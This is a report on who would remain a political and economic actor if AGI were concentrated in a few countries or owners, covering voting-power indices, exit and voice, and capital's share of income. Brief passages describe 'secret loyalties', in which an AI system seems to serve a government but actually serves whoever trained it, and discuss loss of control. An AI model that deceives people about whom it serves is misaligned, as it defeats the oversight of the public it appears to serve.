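# Who remains a political and economic actor if AGI is concentrated in some countries or owners

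## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. With capable robots, it could do physical work too. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one. People now earn, own, vote and bargain in economies that need their work. If machines did nearly all of that work, and a few countries hosted the machines or a minority of people owned them, it is unclear who could still do those things effectively.

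Other writers define AGI differently. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick requires only that a system match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A system could therefore meet his definition without replacing any nurses or plumbers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) requires that the leading models perform as well as any human across a wide range of mental tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for models that exceed any human.

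Full automation means that production no longer needs human labour for any important good or service. AGI alone does not bring this about. Someone has to build the robots and power stations, and running a machine has to cost less than hiring a person. The law may reserve some tasks for humans, such as passing sentence in court, and some customers will pay extra for a human carer. Some people could therefore still sell their labour for years after AGI is developed, which would give them some bargaining power.

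### Hosting, owning, directing and using

Saying that a country or company "has" AGI can mean that it hosts, owns, directs or can use the system, and a different party may do each. If the system runs in a data centre in Texas, the United States hosts it and American law applies there. The company's shareholders own it, and they may live in Oslo or Singapore. Its executives and board direct it, within whatever limits the government sets. The company grants access to users, who need not own shares.

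Owning part of an AI company is already separate from having access to its models. OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers that it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and a stake in OpenAI does not bring that approval. Baidu, by contrast, published the weights of a new model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Companies also run some models without releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers-advice organisation, warns that access to the best systems could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or if competition weakens.

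### Four positions

The facts about a person that matter most for what follows are which country she lives in and whether she can live on what she owns. A host country is one where companies or the state develop and run AGI under that country's law. An excluded country neither runs AGI nor can count on access to it. This includes a country that doesn't run AGI and whose only access is a subscription that a foreign supplier could cancel next month. An owner can live on the income from her capital, while a non-owner depends on wages or transfers.

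A founder in California who holds a tenth of an AI company is an owner in a host country. She can live on her capital and vote for the lawmakers who regulate the data centres. Unlike most shareholders, she also helps to direct the AI systems.

A tenant in Ohio who works in a warehouse office lives under the same federal law and has the same one vote, but he has only his work to sell. If AGI does that work more cheaply, he will need transfer payments. He helps elect a legislature that can tax the companies that could pay for them.

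Suppose Nigeria and Malawi are excluded countries. A rich investor in Lagos may own more AI shares than everyone on the Ohio tenant's street combined. But her dividends come from companies under foreign law, and a government she cannot vote for could tax or freeze them, or forbid her to hold the shares.

A farmer in Malawi owns no shares in AGI companies and has no vote in the countries where they are based. He may earn no wage, since he eats part of what he grows and sells the rest, but he counts as a non-owner because he lives off his own work. AGI might make his medicine cheaper or lower the price of his crop. His government has no AGI companies to tax on his behalf.

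The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. A teacher with a few shares in a retirement account is somewhere between an owner and a non-owner, and a country that runs its own data centres on imported chips may be less secure as a host than it looks.

### Wages, capital income, taxes and transfers

Wages are payment for work. Capital income, such as dividends, interest, rent and business profits, is what people receive for owning things. The state taxes both and pays out some of the money as transfers, such as pensions and unemployment benefit, which require no work in return.

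Imagine a bakery with $100 left after paying its suppliers. It pays $60 in wages and its owners keep $40. A 30 per cent tax on everyone's income raises $18 from the bakers and $12 from the owners, so the state has $30 to spend. Then machines take over all the baking. If sales stay the same and the owners also own the machines, the owners receive the whole $100 and the bakers nothing. The same tax still raises $30, but all of it now comes from the owners. The state will collect less if it taxes wages more heavily than profits, or if the owners can move their profits abroad. In either case, revenue will fall just when the bakers need transfers.

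Most adults depend on wages because work is the one thing nearly all of them can sell, and only a minority own enough to live on. Many people who do not work still depend on wages indirectly, such as children who live on a parent's pay and pensioners whose pensions are funded by current workers' contributions.

Earlier machines did not end this arrangement. Carvalho argues that industrial machinery took over manual tasks that people were not especially good at, and workers moved to tasks that needed more thought. AI competes with people at thinking itself, and he doubts that workers will have more demanding tasks to move to. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose 2023 history of technology, *Power and Progress*, he discusses, expected AI to lower many people's wages without creating mass joblessness. They think the result depends on workers' power to bargain and strike, and on whether a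 technology replaces people or makes them more useful. The two views are closer than they sound, because Acemoglu and Johnson were judging a technology that they thought limited, while Carvalho is exploring what he calls a tail risk, in which AI goes much further than they expected.

### From "humanity" to "which humans"

Early warnings about AI treated humanity as a single party. Carvalho quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* of the same year defined existential risk by the fate of all intelligent life that began on Earth. These warnings described a contest between people and machines in which people had to keep control. Read strictly, they imply that a world in which one person commanded every machine would be a success.

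Carvalho asks instead "who controls those who control the AI". He retells a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme power over the United States, and suggests reading the yogurt as the human elite that AI could create. He suggests that if the best systems keep needing enormous investment and secret knowledge, a few companies in the United States and China could control much of the world's mental labour and cut off countries that displeased them. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less reason to pay for schools or respect elections. Other people might stop learning skills in which they could not compete, and so become less productive than they are now. Of these effects, only the concentration of companies depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up. His worry would therefore remain even if AI were cheap and plentiful, since it could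 still make workers unnecessary.

80,000 Hours raises a similar concern, based on how many people large organisations need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who leads that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, which someone who leads AI systems doesn't have to do. A related argument, called gradual disempowerment, holds that people could lose their influence bit by bit, without anyone seizing power. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than many expect, competition may give everyone access to strong models, and voters may use their remaining power to redistribute the gains.

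This report assumes, but does not predict, that AI systems do what their controllers intend. Carvalho himself calls loss of control a genuine concern, and if it happened, the founder in California might end up as powerless as the farmer in Malawi. Partial failures matter too. 80,000 Hours notes that people who feared their AI might turn on them would be less willing to use it to seize power, and they would presumably still need human staff. It also describes "secret loyalties", in which a system appears to serve a government but actually serves whoever trained it. This is consistent with the assumption, because the system does what its real controller intends, but the public is mistaken about who that is.

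### How far the premise holds today

At the end of 2026, AI systems can complete a fast-growing share of well-defined computer work, but they do not yet replace most employees. The clearest sign of this growth is the Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They gave AI programs 240 paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, which had taken people 29 hours on average, and professionals judged whether each result was as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best model matched the freelancers' work on 2.5 per cent of the jobs. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though better software around the models may explain some of the rise. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent on the ranking of 10 November, almost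 twice the runner-up's score, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

The jobs in the index involve no manual work, no conversations with the client and no projects that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warned that such self-contained tasks cannot show that AI could take over a whole profession. Their institute, Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, has since tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent on the marking scheme. A person still has to find and fix what is wrong in work that is two-thirds right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none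 of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The evidence on robots is narrower. PYMNTS mentions a Google system that sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

Employment figures show no general loss of work. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The fall in unemployment partly reflects a smaller workforce, so it is weaker evidence of a healthy labour market than it seems. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* points to high interest rates and inflation, so the weak hiring may also have little to do with AI.

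Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The paper describes these findings as descriptive rather than causal, because the gap shrinks after allowing for education and some of the divergence began before generative AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed.

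The evidence from Europe is just as mixed. The German ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8 per cent. Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, studied all 27 member states up to 2025 and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), which reports both findings, notes that Eurofound studied a wider age group, 15 to 29, and sorted occupations by actual use of AI rather than potential exposure. An effect on workers aged 20 to 24 might not show up in the wider group.

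Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. According to 80,000 Hours, several heads of AI companies expect it within a few years. In an older survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047 and all human occupations by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the survey worded the question.

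## What makes someone a meaningful political or economic actor

A warehouse worker in Ohio is a consumer when he buys groceries, a worker on his shift and a voter in November. If he leads his colleagues on strike, he is also an organiser, and if his neighbours elect him to the city council, he becomes an office-holder. Owner is the only role he cannot hold if he has nothing to sell but his work.

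| Role | What the person decides | What she can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | What to buy, and from whom | Her custom |
| Worker | Whether to work, and for whom | Her labour |
| Owner | How to use or invest what she owns | Her capital |
| Voter | Whom or what to support | Her vote |
| Organiser | What to ask others to do together | The group's cooperation |
| Office-holder | Whatever her office empowers her to decide | Her approval |

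A person can lose one role and keep the others. Retired people, for example, stop working but still vote. Full automation would end most people's role as workers, but they could keep or lose the other five roles.

A role can bring income, legal rights, influence or leverage, and people often fail to distinguish these when they discuss AI and inequality. Income is the money or goods a person receives. Legal rights are what a court will enforce for her, such as a vote or the title to a house. Influence is the ability to change what other people decide, by whatever means. Leverage is the narrower ability to make others worse off by withholding or disrupting something.

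A lottery winner has a large income but no more say over the national budget than before. A doctor who advises the health minister has influence but little leverage, because the minister loses little if the doctor stops. Train drivers in a country that forbids them to strike have leverage without the legal right to use it. If machines can do the Ohio worker's job, he may keep his right to strike but lose his leverage, because a strike would no longer cause disruption.

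### Beneficiaries and actors

An actor is someone whose choices, alone or with others, can change economic or political outcomes, whereas a beneficiary receives goods or income but cannot affect whether they keep coming. This distinction is based on one that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew between agency and well-being in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*. Sen treated these as two perspectives on a person and held that neither could be reduced to the other. Agency concerns all the goals a person has reason to pursue, which can go beyond her own welfare, as Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* points out. For example, a nurse who stays in a besieged city gives up well-being for a goal of her own.

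Sen also separates what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. A generous monthly payment could greatly raise her well-being without making her any more able to change anything outside her own home. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) describes an agent as someone who "acts and brings about change", and criticises officials who plan the delivery of aid to a "supposedly inert population".

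Sen argues that taking part in public decisions matters in itself, so beneficiaries who are comfortable and secure still lack an important freedom if they have no political rights. He makes a similar point about private life in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, where the authorities order a woman named Natasha to go out for the evening. She would have gone out anyway, but the order still violates her freedom because it takes the choice away from her.

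The other answer is practical. A beneficiary's supplies are safe only as long as someone else wants to provide them. Sen observes that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He explains that rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but elected rulers can lose office over a famine, so they have a reason to prevent one. Famine may be a favourable case for this argument because voters notice it at once. They may be slower to punish a government that lets a benefit payment lose a little of its value every year.

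Sen's idea of agency is wider than the idea of an actor used here because it includes how a person brings up her children or practises her religion. Someone could have a lot of freedom in these matters and still have no effect on what her government or the largest companies do.

### Exit and voice

People who dislike what a company or government does can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned his idea into a game between a government and a citizen to find out when complaining works.

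The game begins after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, such as money through a new tax. Leaving is worth *E* to her, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. Protesting lowers her payoff by *c*. Keeping her loyal is worth *L* to the government.

If she protests and the government ignores her, she will leave only if *E* > 0. If the government expects her to stay, it can keep both the money and her loyalty, so it has no reason to give way. If it expects her to leave, it must choose between the money, worth 1, and her loyalty, worth *L*. It therefore gives way only if *E* > 0 and *L* > 1, meaning that she has somewhere better to go and the government needs her more than it needs the money. If both conditions hold, she will protest as long as 1 − *c*, her gain from winning, is at least *E*. Otherwise she will leave without protesting.

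Suppose a government imposes a tax of 1 on an engineer whose work and support are worth *L* = 3 to it. Moving abroad is worth 0.3 to her, and protesting lowers her payoff by 0.2. She protests, since winning leaves her with 0.8, and the government cancels the tax because keeping her is worth more than the tax. Some years later, machines can do her work and *L* has fallen to 0.5. Her prospects abroad are the same, but the government would now rather keep the tax and lose her.

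Exit in this model means any withdrawal of loyalty, including moving savings, working less or voting against the government. A government that has to win elections may therefore still need the engineer's vote after it stops needing her work. The model also implies that an observer can infer little from a population's silence. People may keep quiet because the government doesn't need them, or because it does need them but knows they cannot leave. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of East Germany, which most observers thought stable until Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989.

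The model treats a group as a single player, so it cannot explain how people come to act together. Those who cannot leave may have more reason to organise. In her presidential address in the American Sociological Association's *American Sociological Review* (2008), Frances Fox Piven asked why people without wealth, office or weapons ever win anything. She answers that people at the top of a society depend on the cooperation of those below them, which she calls "interdependent power".

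Some of Piven's examples are strikes, but many are not. Unemployed people in Argentina blocked roads until the government introduced what she describes as the first unemployment subsidies in Latin America. They had no labour to withhold, so leverage does not always require a job. Piven chose her cases because the protesters won something, so they are not evidence of how often such protests fail. She adds that many of the gains shrank after the protests died down.

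### Why a share is not the same as power

If people owned part of the companies that run AGI, any control they kept over it would depend on how the votes add up. Each share usually carries one vote. *Don't Be a Dummy* (2010), a post on a corporate-law blog, explains that California's corporation law, for example, gives one vote to each share rather than to each shareholder.

Suppose a company decides by simple majority and has two shareholders, with 51 and 49 per cent of the votes. The smaller shareholder can never change a result, despite owning almost half of the company. If three people hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent, any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have equal power although their holdings differ.

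The Banzhaf index, named after the law professor John Banzhaf, measures a shareholder's voting power. The calculation covers every group of shareholders that has enough votes to win. A member of a winning group is critical if the group would lose without her. Her index is the number of groups in which she is critical, divided by the sum of that number for all shareholders.

With holdings of 51 and 49, the winning groups are the first holder alone and the two together. The first holder is critical in both groups and the second in neither, so their indices are 1 and 0. With holdings of 40, 30 and 30, the winning groups are the three possible pairs and all three holders together. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody is critical in the group of three, since any two members could win without the third. Each holder therefore has two of the six critical positions and an index of one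 third.

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed an index of voting power. If shareholders join a group one at a time, the one whose votes first give the group a majority is pivotal. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. If two shareholders hold 51% and 49% of the votes, the larger holder is pivotal in both orders, so her index is 1 and the other's is 0. If three hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the second to join is always pivotal. Each is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

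The two indices agree in these cases, but they are not equivalent, as *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* makes clear. They differ when the holdings are 50, 49 and 1:

| Votes held (per cent) | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 49 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

On either index, the person with 1 per cent has as much power as the person with 49, because the largest holder needs the support of only one of them, and either will do. Bajuri, Chakravarty and Hashim (2014) conclude that the size of a shareholding is a poor guide to control. It does measure the holder's wealth and exposure to risk.

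Voting rules matter as much as holdings. If a merger needs two thirds of the votes, the holder of 49 per cent can block it, and both indices for that holder rise from 0 to one half. Some companies also issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Neither index reflects who the shareholders are. If the two people with 30 per cent each are sisters who always vote together, the holder of 40 per cent will lose every vote against them.

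### One vote among millions

An ordinary voter almost never decides an election. Suppose 1,000,001 people each toss a coin to choose between two candidates. One voter decides the result only if the other million split exactly in half, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,250. If each voter instead had a 51 per cent chance of choosing the first candidate, the chance of an exact split would be far below one in a trillion. If a meaningful actor had to have a fair chance of deciding something alone, hardly any voter would ever have been one.

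The usual reply is that voters hold their influence jointly and equally. A single voter can do very little, but half a million and one of them can remove a government. The Banzhaf index fits this reply. Each of the 1,000,001 voters has the same tiny index, which is above zero because some possible majorities would fail without her. The shareholder with 49 per cent has an index of zero, and she would still lose if she divided her shares among a thousand friends who always voted together.

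Joint influence has to satisfy two further conditions. First, the vote must change something, since people whose ruler ignores elections all lack influence equally. Second, the majorities must be ones that could realistically form. An ethnic minority with 30 per cent of the votes has the same index per person as everyone else, but if no other party will ever work with it, its members lose every time. A voter is therefore an actor if she belongs to, or could realistically join, a group that can change the result and needs people in her position to do so.

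### Access to AI agents

If people lose the leverage their work gave them, AI itself might give them another way to get things done. AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) argues that access to agents will affect who has power, because an agent is more like an employee than a tool. Someone who runs a thousand of them is in effect directing a workforce. A tenants' group that could never afford lawyers and researchers might use agents to draft a housing bill and run the campaign for it.

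Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether people can get an AI agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They see promise in "universal basic agency", which treats agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever their aims. Everyone would be entitled to agents good enough to make a real difference, even if other people had better ones or more of them. They leave open whether a government should offer its own agent or subsidise private ones. They also cite a 2025 essay by Seb Krier on how agents could make bargaining easy enough for people to settle many matters directly, and proposals from 2024 and 2025 for public AI infrastructure.

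Most of the doubts come from the same paper. Many users would reach their agents through a company's servers and would have little control over changes to the model or the terms of access. Publishing a model's weights removes that dependence, but running the model still takes hardware and expertise. People with few other resources would probably rely on their agents most, and so suffer most if the service failed. A single state provider might lock everyone into one system. Governments might allow only weaker versions to be exported, which would leave the farmer in Malawi with a worse agent than the worker in Ohio.

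An agent may also help its user less against better-equipped opponents. An agent that finds and claims a benefit for its user is worth having however many agents other people own. But in a dispute over rent, the landlord's agents may be faster, better informed and far more numerous, and a basic agent may only keep its user from losing immediately. Having more agents can improve results on hard tasks, but the gains may shrink sharply when the agents are much alike, according to research that Sharp and colleagues review. Hardly anyone has yet measured how contests between unequal agents turn out.

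AI agents would let people do more and could make it much easier for them to organise, but would give them little leverage by themselves. A provider loses one monthly fee if a user cancels her subscription, but she may lose most of her ability to act if the provider cuts off her access.

### Hard cases

A pensioner has no labour to withhold, and lives on what the state or a fund pays her. She is still an actor if she can vote in elections that change governments. Pensioners are numerous, and many younger voters want the same pension later, so a party that cuts pensions risks losing votes. People can therefore remain actors without working, but this may not hold for a whole population, because today's pensioners live in states that still need other people's work.

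The shareholder with 49 per cent may receive millions in dividends, but in the company's decisions she is a beneficiary. She can sell her shares. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes Hirschman on the "Wall Street rule", by which investors who dislike the management sell their shares instead of arguing. In the terms of the game, she has a good exit, but the company may not depend on her, because it keeps the capital it has already raised and someone else buys the shares. Her sale hurts only if it lowers the share price when the company needs new money or pays its managers in shares.

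Citizens of a rich oil monarchy can have free health care, secure public jobs and no way to vote the ruler out. If oil pays for everything and foreigners do much of the work, these citizens are beneficiaries with high incomes. They may still have some leverage if the ruler fears unrest, and his generosity may be a sign that he does.

A foreign nanny in a large city may be poorer than any of these people and have no vote where she lives. But if all the nannies stayed at home, many lawyers, accountants and managers could not go to work, as Piven pointed out in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. That makes the nannies economic actors if they can act together. A single nanny has little leverage if her employer can have her deported and hire another within a week. If a machine could look after children, the nannies would lose their collective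 leverage too.

The last case is a man whose father gives him a million dollars a year and can stop at any time. As a consumer, the man has more choice than almost anyone. But even if his father never threatens him, he has reason to keep his father happy in everything he says and does. Some philosophers call such a position domination. He can escape it by saving enough over some years to live on his own capital. Someone who receives only food, housing and access to a machine can't escape this way, because they have nothing to save.

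These people are actors in some matters and beneficiaries in others, so any test has to specify which decision it covers. The following questions apply to a person together with the people she could realistically join. She is an actor if the answer to either of the first two is yes. The other three concern how secure her position is.

1. Could they win a vote, or some other formal decision, against the wishes of whoever controls AGI?
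2. Could they withhold or disrupt something, at a price they can bear, that would cost the other side more than giving way?
3. Could she change her employer, supplier or country without losing most of what she has?
4. If someone can stop her income or her access to AI, would doing so cost that person anything?
5. Would a court enforce her rights against the government or company that runs the AI, and would they obey it?

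## Income and wealth when machines replace labour

Most people live on wages and save from them. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end both the wages and the saving, and that nearly all wealth would eventually belong to whoever was richest when it happened, or to their heirs.

Trammell and Patel argue that once AI and robots can replace workers, extra machines no longer need people to operate them, so capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Capital ownership is far more unequal than wages, so incomes would become at least as unequal as ownership. The rich also save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so the gap would keep growing. Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

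They use "full automation" to mean that every good has a close machine-made substitute and that capital is plentiful. They do not claim that nobody will work, and they allow that wages might even be very high. They do not predict when full automation will happen.

### How easily machines replace workers

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour depended on each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner keeps digging new ones, the price of water falls faster than the supply grows, and the owners earn less in total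 than before.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly this happens. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often assume that it stays the same however much capital there is, which gives the constant-elasticity production function:

(*Y*/*A*)ʳ = *aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

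*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. *A* stands for overall productivity, and *a* is the weight of capital in production. If firms pay for each machine and each worker what the last one adds to output, income divides like this:

capital share ÷ labour share = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)ʳ

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so it receives $1 for every $2 paid to workers. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is ½, and the ratio of capital income to wages rises tenfold (the square root of 100), from 1:2 to 10:2. Capital then receives about 83 per cent of income. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value, which leaves capital with about 0.5 per cent.

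| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 |

In the bottom row, labour's share of income falls from 67 to 17 per cent, but the wage quadruples because total income is sixteen times as large.

Wages rise in every row because the example only adds machines of the same kind. When machines take over new tasks, *a* in the formula goes up. If *a* jumped from a third to 0.9 before anyone built more machines, the wage would fall by 85 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 53-fold to restore the wage. Workers could therefore be poorer for a long time, even if their wages eventually rise above the original level.

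*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly calculates the percentage change in wages as the percentage rise in output per worker minus the percentage fall in labour's share. If output per worker rises by 10 per cent and labour's share falls by 4 per cent of its former size, wages rise by about 6 per cent. In the paper's main calibration, wages rise while labour's share falls. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, both fall.

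Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, so the data do not show the world Trammell and Patel describe, as they acknowledge. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input. They claim that advanced AI will raise the elasticity, which past estimates can neither support nor refute.

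It is also unclear how much capital's and labour's shares of income have already changed. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in American business outside farming has recently reached as much as 44 per cent, against a historical range of 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker finds it very surprising that workers still get about 60 per cent of income after two centuries of automation, and cites research finding that the labour share has not fallen at all when the accounting is consistent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that much of the measured rise in the capital share may come from housing and from firms raising prices further above cost. It adds that the elasticity may not be stable.

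Labour's share could also fall because investors keep accumulating machines. *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021) starts from the fact that an investor can own a thousand machines but nobody can own a thousand people's labour. Workers who want to earn more have to learn new skills, and there is a limit to how much each can learn. In the paper's model, machines become cheap relative to wages as investors accumulate them, so firms automate more tasks, even without technical progress.

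### Whether capital could take everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 per cent, but argues that it need not approach 100 per cent. People add machines only while the return covers depreciation (the value machines lose each year) plus what savers want for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent. Once machines are so plentiful that the return falls to that level, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share stops rising.

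Suppose machines at first return 15 per cent a year before depreciation and lose 5 per cent of their value each year, and savers want a net return of 3 per cent. Capital per worker then grows until the return before depreciation falls to 8 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and capital's share of income starts at one third, this happens after capital per worker has grown about elevenfold, and the capital share stops rising at about 63 per cent.

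The return in this example would never fall below 5 per cent, however many machines people built. If AI tripled overall productivity, that minimum would be 15 per cent, well above the hurdle, and capital could grow without limit. So Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires sufficiently productive machines as well as an elasticity above 1.

Albrecht's best point is that fast progress also raises the hurdle, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. He thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value each year, and Trammell and Patel cite the same figure for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Returns would then have to stay above 33 per cent for ever. But obsolescence limits capital growth less than wear and tear does, because a chip that loses value when a cheaper one comes out still works, and the investor's next dollar buys more computing power than her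 last one did.

He is less convincing when he says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for workers. In the standard formula, it would still have some value. If a robot does a job for $3 an hour, an employer will still pay an equally fast person up to $3. Labour's share of income approaches zero only as robots multiply or become cheaper.

Scarce land and raw materials could also stop capital from growing. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of total income at about 5 per cent and think it may stay low for a long time. They presume that the share would rise to 100 per cent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. The owners of the land under the factories would then receive the income, and owning the robots would matter less.

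Wages might survive even if the set of tasks that need people shrinks towards nothing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on whether machines take over the remaining human tasks faster than better tools and more capital raise what people earn from the tasks they keep. If human tasks shrink by 5 per cent a year and earnings per task grow by 6 per cent, total labour income rises slowly. If the two rates are reversed, it falls towards zero.

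### Comparative advantage and human services

Many economists expect people to keep some work through comparative advantage. Two parties gain from dividing up work even if one is better at everything, as long as each does what it is relatively good at. Suppose a robot is a hundred times as fast as a person at programming but only five times as fast at cleaning. If robots are scarce, their owners will keep them programming and pay people to clean.

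Comparative advantage guarantees that some work is left for people, but not that it pays a decent wage. If anyone can get another robot for $1 an hour, and it cleans five rooms in that time, a person who cleans one room an hour can earn at most 20 cents an hour. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who invoke comparative advantage keep assuming humans will stay useful enough for it to protect them. He quotes the programmer Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI did all his work for less than it costs him to eat.

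Some customers may insist on a human, whatever a machine costs. Parents might want a human teacher, and few people would pay to watch robots play tennis. Trammell and Patel accept that such jobs could last, but they think labour's share of income depends on whether people see the machine-made version as a reasonable substitute. If people don't, and move most of their spending to the human version as everything else gets cheap, labour's share could even rise.

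If everyone spends 10 per cent of their income on services that only people can provide, and these services need no machines, wages make up 10 per cent of all income. With output per worker sixteen times higher, as in the bottom row of the table, average pay is still 2.4 times what it was when wages made up two thirds of income. If people spend only 1 per cent on human services, average pay falls by about three quarters. Nobody knows which share is more realistic, because people have not yet had this choice. Pay could also be very unequal, since a famous tennis player might earn more than all the carers in a town combined.

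### Who owns the capital

A larger capital share raises inequality only if people own capital more unequally than they earn wages, which they do by a wide margin. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

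If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income went to capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to that for wealth, 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure than 0.75, perhaps 0.95, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate. They see little reason for automation to raise the value of an ordinary house in Kansas City, which doesn't help anyone make chips or robots, whereas shares in companies should gain much more.

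The figure for shares is an estimate based on the holdings of four groups in 2023. The richest 1 per cent of households owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent and the poorest half owned 1 per cent. Newer official figures look similar. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 per cent held $28.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The richest 0.1 per cent held $13.3 trillion of that, almost half, and households between the 90th and 99th percentiles held a further $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's series for those groups. The poorest half held 1.1 per cent of the total in early 2026, according to its *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

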